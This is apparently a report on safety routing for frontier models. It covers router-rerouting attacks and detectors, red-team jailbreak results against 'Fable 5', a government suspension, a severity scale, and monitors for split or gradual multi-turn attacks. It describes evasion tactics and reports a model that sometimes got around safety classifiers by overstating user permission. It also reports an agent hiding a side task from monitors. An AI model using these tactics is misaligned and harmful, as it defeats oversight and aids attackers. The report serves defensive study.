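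The researchers attacked four open-source routers, including the three kinds that Kassem and colleagues tested. Each router chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, and the researchers set its threshold so that half of the unaltered requests went to each model. For the safety bypass, they used 50 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in four versions disguised by known jailbreaks, for a total of 250 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

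| Router | No attack on the router | Attacker sees the router's scores | Attacker has no access to the router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

On their own, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral to 76%. The most successful attack on the matrix-factorisation router raised the share of prompts sent to Mixtral from 50% to 96.2%. If the attack changed only which model answered, about 73.5% of the prompts should have received harmful answers. The researchers measured 73.4%, so the attack did not need to make GPT-4o more likely to answer harmfully.

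The other three routers resisted the attacks better, and one attack on the language-model router slightly reduced the number of harmful answers. The last column probably overstates what a complete outsider could do, because the researchers used the same four routers when they prepared the attack shown there.

Attackers found it easier to steer requests towards the strong model than towards the weak one. On school maths problems, attackers who could see the scores moved 86% to 99% of the problems meant for Mixtral to GPT-4o, depending on the router, and 10% to 95% of those meant for GPT-4o to Mixtral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text an attacker adds makes a request look more complex, and these routers send complex requests to the strong model.

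Cost escalation is the closer comparison because someone attacking Fable 5 also wants the strong model to answer. But a risk router doesn't sort by complexity, and it may flag odd text as suspicious. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about Fable 5.

Quality hijacking also has a counterpart in risk routing. Fable 5's classifiers read files and search results, so text planted in a document could send an honest user's request to the weaker model. When Anthropic red-teamed Fable 5, it looked for the opposite error, harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

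### A detector for altered requests

Zhang and colleagues built a detector, also called RerouteGuard, that screens each request before it reaches the router. A small text classifier compares the new request with four ordinary requests and drops it if most of the comparisons suggest tampering. The check takes about 0.009 seconds, which is faster than any of the four routers.

In tests with equal numbers of ordinary and altered requests, the detector was right at least 99% of the time on every benchmark. With the detector installed, none of the attacks in the main test succeeded. However, the test attacks used the same three methods as the attacks in the training data, with different wording. The results are therefore good evidence that the detector works against known methods, but much weaker evidence that it would work against new ones.

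The researchers compared their detector with several existing defences. A filter for garbled text missed every attack written in readable language. PromptGuard, a widely used safety classifier, caught most attacks but also flagged nearly all the ordinary requests. When the four routers decided by majority vote, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded. Voting would have stopped many of these attacks if the routers had made independent mistakes, but the same added text fooled most of them at once.

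The detector did worse against attackers who adapted to it. An attacker who could see only its scores never succeeded, but one who also had access to its internals succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. Anthropic doesn't publish its classifiers, so outsiders can't attack them with this much knowledge, but they can learn from fallback notices whether an attempt has failed.

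False positives could limit the detector's use. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average on the benchmarks, and about 4% of a separate set of 11,421 difficult questions. If attackers altered 1 in 10,000 requests, a detector with a false-positive rate of 2.5% would drop about 250 honest requests for every attack.

### Red-teaming Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, building ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most testers worked from these tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, chose its own approach.

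Anthropic counts a jailbreak as universal if it unblocks most or all cybersecurity tasks, and as task-specific if it gets only one task done.

| Tester | Target | Effort | What got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, and sometimes several steps of a malicious agent task |
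| Public bug bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of a set of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw, and several simpler tasks |
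| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Nothing |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No complete task, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |

None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, but the UK institute came closer in a few days than the bounty participants did in 1,000 hours. Its first jailbreak, which took a few hours to develop, worked on single questions in more than one area of hacking. By the release, the institute could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a long task, and it was still working on changes that might achieve this. It warned that these were interim results and that the time it took doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

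The jailbreak wasn't universal by Anthropic's definition, because it didn't unblock most tasks. It could still have been useful to somebody who only wanted advice on one step of an attack.

The bounty participants were more restricted than a real attacker might be. They could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Most of the attempts were also against Opus 4.8, whose safeguards use the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5's but a different activation probe. Only the 2,000 private submissions tested Fable 5. None succeeded, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15% per submission (95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who made enough attempts would have a good chance of succeeding at least once.

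Anthropic's automated attacker didn't have these handicaps, because it was a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training and could back up and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic adds that some of the tasks were simple and dual-use, and it doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness.

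The true rate may still be higher than 5%. Anthropic built this attacker as part of its work on the classifiers, which it trained on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize this attacker's methods. A stronger model than Opus 4.7 might also succeed more often.

Trajectory Labs needed another five days to adapt its Firefox method after Anthropic changed the safeguards. This suggests that regular updates can make attackers redo much of their work, which supports Anthropic's plan to patch jailbreaks as they appear. It also shows that at least one method still worked after an update, once it was adapted.

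### What a failed search can show

A search that finds no universal jailbreak can still put a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. Suppose testers would find one every *m* hours on average, at a constant rate. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is then exp(−*t*/*m*). After 1,000 hours without a find, *m* is at least 334 hours with 95% confidence, because if *m* were smaller, the chance of finding none in that time would be below 5%. A team of eight working full time could put in 334 hours in about a week.

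On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, Anthropic said that all testers, including the US and UK governments, had tested for thousands of hours in total. Even finding nothing in 3,000 hours would show only that *m* is at least about 1,000.

The constant rate is a generous assumption, since hours of work by different people aren't interchangeable. If 200 amateurs each spend five hours, nobody tests an attack that takes an expert 40 hours to build. The UK institute's result illustrates this, because its second stage extended its first. The tests by Cunningham and colleagues are another reason for caution, because outside experts broke a system closely related to one that had withstood the bounty hunters.

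Real attackers are worse off than testers in other ways. Anthropic can close their accounts, and many attackers have less skill than a professional red team. But they have no deadline, and they don't have to report what they find.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim they are fully secure. It promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. The tests roughly support the several-day estimate, although the UK institute's progress suggests that a few days may be close to the limit. This delay protects people only if Anthropic notices the attack before it succeeds. Red-teaming doesn't test that, because Anthropic has no reason to stop testers it has invited.

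### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised its automated attacker's set of tasks and ran each model eight times. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, even though its safeguards interrupt honest users less often.

Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. By the calculation above, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak only shows that the average search would take at least 25 hours.

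The company reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work, because the model had only found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model.

10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. It failed on all 100 harmful questions, which suggests a success rate below 3% on similar ones (95% confidence).

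In its summary of the results, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than having found no universal jailbreak, because according to the system card a critical jailbreak would also have to be easy to discover, be easy to turn into an attack and give the attacker a large gain. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to develop might not qualify.

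Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, and found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Sometimes it did so by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. A router can therefore receive a false claim of permission from the agent even when the user is honest.

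None of these results automatically applies to Fable 5.2. Each activation probe works with only one model, so a new model needs a new probe and new tests. If the new model is better at hacking, each request that gets past the router can do more harm.

### The suspension of June 2026

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, people claimed that someone had broken its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one such claim, made by a hacker who specialises in AI. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

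The US government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

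Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic had so far received only verbal evidence. It called the finding narrow and objected to its use as grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to the whole industry.

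The government had some reason to worry about even a small breach. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep this ability from the public. The UK institute had also shown that testers can extend a limited jailbreak within days.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

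This is convincing evidence for the flaws in Amazon's report, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. It doesn't show what the method could have done with harder flaws that weaker models can't find, and Anthropic's account doesn't include a test of the method on those.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the method. The government let a group of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure that the classifier blocks the method "in over 99% of cases". In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker, which would mean that repeating the attempt gains little. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards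 and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic gives no number for the extra false positives that the new classifier caused in routine coding, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the benefit. That benefit was small if weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic has since changed its rules as well as its classifiers. When Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, its attacker got the model to identify known flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Similar behaviour had led to the suspension in June, but Anthropic didn't count this as a breach because its policy now permits such work.

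### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate the seriousness of Amazon's finding. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

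- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or well known it is.

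The scale separates a clearly minor breach from a clearly serious one. Amazon's method gave no capability gain, by Anthropic's account, because weaker models could do the same work, so it would rate level 0. A publicly known prompt that let anyone use the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 would score highly on all four criteria and rate level 4. Outsiders who have the report can also check the capability gain, which is the most important score, because many of the weaker models are available to anyone.

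The scale has more trouble between these extremes, because it adds the scores together. The scores below are invented.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts spend months on a method that reveals one unknown, critical flaw in widely used software, and keep it secret | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A moderately well-known trick gives novices slight help with a few minor tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

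The first case could lead to far more damage, yet both get the same provisional level. The draft allows for this by listing a critical new flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level. Because the sum doesn't separate the serious breach from the minor one in such cases, the distinction depends on the reviewers' judgement. If the reviewers work for the developer, they have an interest in a low rating.

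Scoring the capability gain also requires tests, which the developer may not have run. In June, Anthropic gave the weaker models the same work as Fable 5. But for the four exploits that Trajectory Labs obtained with the help of Fable 5.1 and a second model, Anthropic writes only that it expects weaker models to do as well unaided. If so, the capability gain is zero and these breaches rate level 0; otherwise they rate higher.

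A jailbreak's rating can also become too high or too low over time. A given jailbreak adds less capability as weaker models improve, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell. But attackers can also develop a jailbreak further, which makes its earlier rating too low. After a few hours, the UK institute's method worked only for single questions, but two days later it sometimes worked for several steps of an attack.

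## Conversations that change subject

A router that reads only the latest message knows little about where the conversation is heading. Three kinds of conversation cause trouble.

People usually change the subject innocently. For example, a programmer asks how a computer virus in the news worked, then goes back to her spreadsheet. The earlier messages are now misleading, so the router should ignore them.

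In a gradual approach, each message goes only slightly further than the last. A user might ask how password managers work, then ask how malware has defeated them, and finally ask for a program that does the same. The last message is openly harmful, but by then the model may have supplied most of what the user needs.

In a split task, no single message is openly harmful. A user might ask an agent for a copy of a company's login page, then for a polite email asking staff to confirm their details, then for a script that saves whatever visitors type. Web designers make all three requests, but the results can be combined into a tool for stealing passwords.

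A router has to use earlier messages to catch users who work up to a risky request gradually or split a risky task across several messages, but it has to ignore those messages to handle an innocent change of subject well. The kind of conversation isn't known in advance.

### What five messages can show

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of message is six times as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. Each such message multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by six:

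odds after *n* messages = 1/9,999 × 6^*n*

| Suspicious messages | Probability that the user is malicious |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 44% |

A router that judges each message on its own estimates a 0.06% chance of harm for each of the five. With the invented costs used earlier, a developer should divert a request to a weaker model if the chance of harm is above about 0.1%, or refuse it above 1% if no weaker model is available. The router would therefore let all five messages through. A router that combined the evidence across messages would divert the second message or, if no weaker model were available, refuse the third.

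The 44% depends on the messages being independent evidence, which they often aren't. Suppose 10 of the 9,999 honest users are security professionals who send such messages as often as attackers do, while the average rate for all honest users stays the same. After five messages, the chance that the user is malicious is then only about 8%. Further messages could never raise it above 1 in 11, because the attacker and the 10 professionals send them equally often.

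### Three ways to use the history

The most direct remedy is to score the whole conversation at each request. Fable 5's classifiers evidently read earlier messages, since an old flagged request can trigger another fallback. In its red-teaming, 10a Labs found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared. The main model can also take earlier messages into account. Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced.

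Rereading the full history after every message takes a lot of compute, however. Over 50 equally long messages, a separate classifier that does this processes 1,275 messages' worth of text instead of 50. Storing intermediate results reduces this work, and an activation probe avoids most of it because the main model has already processed the history. Old context also causes new false positives. If the programmer's question about the virus set off the classifier, her spreadsheet question may set it off again because the earlier question is still in the history.

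An option that takes less compute is to keep a running score and update it after each message. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes one that tracks how far the conversation's meaning has drifted, what has been disclosed and whether refusals are softening. The paper evaluates such a detector partly by how soon it reacts. A stored score survives when an agent replaces its older messages with a summary. But drift alone is weak evidence, because honest users also move between unrelated subjects.

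Attackers can also lower a running risk score by sending harmless messages. Suppose 60% of a malicious user's messages look suspicious, compared with 10% of an honest user's. Each suspicious message multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by six, and each other message multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. An attacker who sends three bland messages for every suspicious one multiplies the odds by 6 × 0.44³, or about 0.5, and so looks less suspicious than when he started. The developer could prevent this by never letting the score fall. But an honest user who sends 50 messages has about a 57% chance of sending at least five that look suspicious, and those would raise the score permanently.

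The third remedy is to check again at each tool call, when the agent is about to run a command, change a file or send an email. This catches harm that begins in the middle of a task, including harm from instructions planted in a document. It also requires many more checks, so false flags accumulate over a long task. If the checker reads only the current action, it can still miss a harmful task split into steps that look normal on their own, such as saving the text from a web form.

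### From short prompts to long ones

In a Google DeepMind study of probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues measured how well classifiers perform on long and changing inputs. They built long prompts by surrounding requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers also generated conversations that began innocently or ambiguously and became malicious over several turns, and similar-looking security conversations that never became malicious.

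Each probe's threshold was set using only short prompts. The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% | 8% |
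| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but the weights still have to add up to one, so the surrounding code can dilute the signal.

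Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt keeps the rest of the text from diluting it, but each extra stretch of text adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose one harmless ten-token stretch in a million scores high enough to be flagged. A harmless 1,000-token prompt would then trigger a flag about 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token one about 9%. The linear probe that used its highest moving average had this problem. It caught nearly all the long and gradual attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

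Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with the ten-token window for further work. It was trained without long prompts but performed nearly as well as the probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the overall error further, although the uncertainty in this result was large. Google has since used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini.

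Gradual attacks remained much harder to detect than long ones. The chosen probe missed 26% of them, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many but flagged more of the harmless security conversations (20%, compared with 11% for the probe). This last comparison is shaky because the test probably included only 61 harmless conversations, of which Gemini would have flagged 12 and the probe 7. The estimate of 61 comes from the published percentages for these conversations, which are all multiples of 1/61.

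All these classifiers read only the input, so they can't use what the model wrote or did in reply, which is often the best evidence in an agent's task.

### Monitors for split tasks

In 2025, Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, a language model that reads a growing series of requests and judges them as a whole. They tested it on DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful agent tasks they had split into innocent-looking parts. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harm harder to recognise.

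Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) retested this idea in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* and also tested whether the flag came at a useful moment. They used 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, typically split into seven requests, and 583 harmless ones. Gemma 4, an open model, wrote the agent's replies and its tool results.

Each harmful task has a marked window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the main example, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and posts the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would stop work that looks innocent, and a flag at message 71 would be too late.

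The table gives results for four monitors, all using Gemma 4, with false positives limited to 10% of harmless conversations. The last column covers a separate set of tasks, in which the harmful instruction came from a tool result instead of the user.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | First flag inside the window | Planted instructions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
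| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation | The combined intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | No threshold met the limit |
| The whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Quotations that another step picks from the conversation | The quotations | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

Reading the history helps: the monitor that read one message at a time missed 22% of the split tasks, while the others missed 4% to 7%. The original approach of judging combined intent was no better than guessing on planted instructions, where the user's own requests are innocent. Judging the agent's current action using the whole conversation as context worked on both kinds of attack. This supports combining two of the remedies, so that a router checks each tool call using the conversation history.

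The low scores for timing come almost entirely from early flags. Some of these flags come at the right time for a router. The combined-intent monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to the harm, which is when a router should switch models. When the researchers allowed for this, the combined-intent monitor did about as well as the monitor that judged actions. But other early flags were on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and in one of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, the conversation contained nothing harmful yet.

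Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused. When it refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions on most of the models tested. The combined-intent monitor usually rated the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion. A router with this fault could move the conversation to a weaker model just after the strong one had correctly refused, and the weaker model might not refuse if the user tried again.

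A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high for routing, because so little real traffic is harmful. The conversations are synthetic, and Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good results on them don't show robustness against a deliberate attacker.

There is some evidence for running scores as well. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Giving the monitors more history didn't help, and only a monitor that kept a running suspicion score caught the agent.

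No monitor of this kind can catch a task that the attacker splits between accounts or between companies' models, because no single conversation contains the whole task. In Anthropic's red-teaming, the testers who got working exploits from Fable 5.1 had also used a second model.

### Flags after 27 turns

Fable 5's safeguards raised 407 flags in 410 ExploitBench attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The delay is somewhat surprising, because the task from the start is to build an exploit. Anthropic doesn't explain the delay, but the model starts with the patch that fixes the flaw, and studying a patch may look like ordinary debugging.

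How much harm a late flag allows depends on what the agent has achieved by then. ExploitBench suits this measurement because it divides the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any program the attacker chooses. Mythos 5 without safeguards completed an average of 10.44 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns. Anthropic published no count for Fable 5, so nobody outside the company knows how many steps it completed before the flags.

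The attempts could also have varied widely in length. If half ended after 4 turns and half after 50, the average would still be 27, and the longer ones might have got much further. Anthropic also doesn't describe what happened in the three attempts that the safeguards never flagged.

Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives no more help on cybersecurity tasks than Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when a classifier flags a request, because the classifiers consistently flag these tests. This suggests that Anthropic inferred the result from the flags and didn't measure how much help the two models give together. The inference would be safe if the flags came on the first turn. After 27 turns, however, Opus 4.8 may start from work by Fable 5 that it couldn't have done alone.

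### What the weaker model inherits

OpenAI switches models for single messages, but Fable 5's fallback lasts until the user switches back, so the weaker model may do much of the remaining work. It inherits the strong model's answers and, in an agent's task, every file the strong model has changed.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the value of this inheritance in ordinary programming. They gave agents 500 real software faults to repair and switched models partway through, at one of seven points. In some runs the second model received the full history, and in others only the changed files. The table gives the share of tasks solved. The single-model figures vary between rows because each row includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

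| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Switch with full history | Switch with files only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |

With the full history, the weaker model made up 50% of its disadvantage in the Claude pair and 79% in the GPT pair. A false positive late in a task therefore hurts honest users less than the gap between the models suggests. The inherited work also makes fallback a weaker safeguard. If exploit development works like bug fixing, an attacker whose task falls back to the weaker model after 27 turns keeps part of the stronger model's advantage. Nobody has published this measurement for exploits, and the inherited work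 may help less there, because Opus 4.8 often gets partway to an exploit but rarely finishes one.

A developer could withhold the conversation history from the weaker model after a flag. In these tests, that reduced the weaker model's gain but didn't remove it, since the edited files still helped. It would also leave every wrongly flagged user with a model that can't see the earlier conversation.

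Switching back to a stronger model works less well. When a strong model took over from a weak one with the full history, it recovered less than half of the performance gap between them. It did better when it received only the files, probably because it no longer followed the weaker model's mistakes. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found the same pattern when models changed between sessions. Raw history generally helped a weaker successor and hurt a stronger one, even among cases where the earlier work was equally correct. The paper recommends summarising a weaker model's work before a stronger model continues it.

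A programmer who gets a mistaken fallback may therefore lose quality even after she returns to Fable 5. For the Claude pair, Ganz and colleagues found that restarting the task with the strong model was more successful than continuing and cost less, at $0.90 per task instead of $1.61, including the cost of the abandoned work. Starting a new session also removes the flagged message from the history, which unfortunately an attacker can do too.

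### How switching changes behaviour

A model can answer noticeably differently when another model wrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every answer except the last, which a second model wrote. They tried all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on two tests. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over the conversation, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with conversations the second model wrote entirely. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs, and chance alone would produce about four.

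The largest gains came when a weaker model took over after a stronger one had given good answers. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5, the combination most like Fable 5's fallback, made no significant difference on either test. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each answer and watching the first answers after a switch especially closely.

In the other test, which asked questions about a passage, the second model sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers when it should have gone back to the text. A similar tendency could be dangerous after a flag if the new model treated the first model's harmful help as a sign that more was acceptable. Anthropic tests for something close to this by inserting harmful replies into a conversation as if the model had written them. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, was less likely than Mythos 5 to go along with such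 a history, so it is safer in this respect.

According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a substitute model's style also drifts towards that of the model whose conversation it inherits, most strongly at the start of a reply. Closed commercial models drifted less than the models the researchers ran themselves. Because of this drift, users may not notice a switch from the writing alone, which is another reason to announce it.

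Anthropic has tested the complete system, with classifiers and fallback switched on. For Fable 5, an AI investigator tried about 440 times to get harmful help, with a limit of 50 actions per attempt. Over half of the conversations fell back to Opus. Overall, Fable 5 with its safeguards cooperated less with misuse than Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards.

Anthropic reports that in a later audit of Fable 5.1, falling back to a less well-behaved model caused minor regressions on several measures. It adds that the fallback model is also less able to give dangerous help, and that at such low scores the audit mostly measures willingness to give slight help. A hard block avoids the problem by ending the conversation, but leaves a wrongly flagged user without help. The published scores are averages over whole investigations, so they don't show whether the fallback model behaves worse when it continues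 another model's conversation than when it handles the whole conversation itself.

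## Separate models and access for vetted users

A developer can make some routing decisions before any request arrives. It can give vetted users a less restricted version of the model. It can also offer the public a model trained without the dangerous material.

### One set of weights, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, which Anthropic lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. A person's account determines which version they can use, so Anthropic decides this once instead of at every request.

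Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities and differ only in access. Someone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers can do everything Mythos 5 allows, and a thief who stole the weights would face no classifiers. This design lets Anthropic train only one frontier model and move the boundary between the two versions by retraining a classifier, as it did for biology in August 2026.

The fallback models differ in capability. In Anthropic's Firefox trials, Opus 4.8 wrote some working exploits, though far fewer than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the difference when it reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests.

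In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-class models. Such safeguards were hard to make both strong and precise. About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards whose wide safety margin made them imprecise. This choice mostly burdens professionals in security and biology, and Anthropic's remedy for them is vetted access.

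### How the cybersecurity programmes admit users

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
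| Red Team | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details. A company's own red team must show that it has an established security programme, that its testers are skilled, and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier.

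OpenAI has renamed its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to Daybreak and split it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. The access each tier provides depends on the model, according to OpenAI.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
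| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
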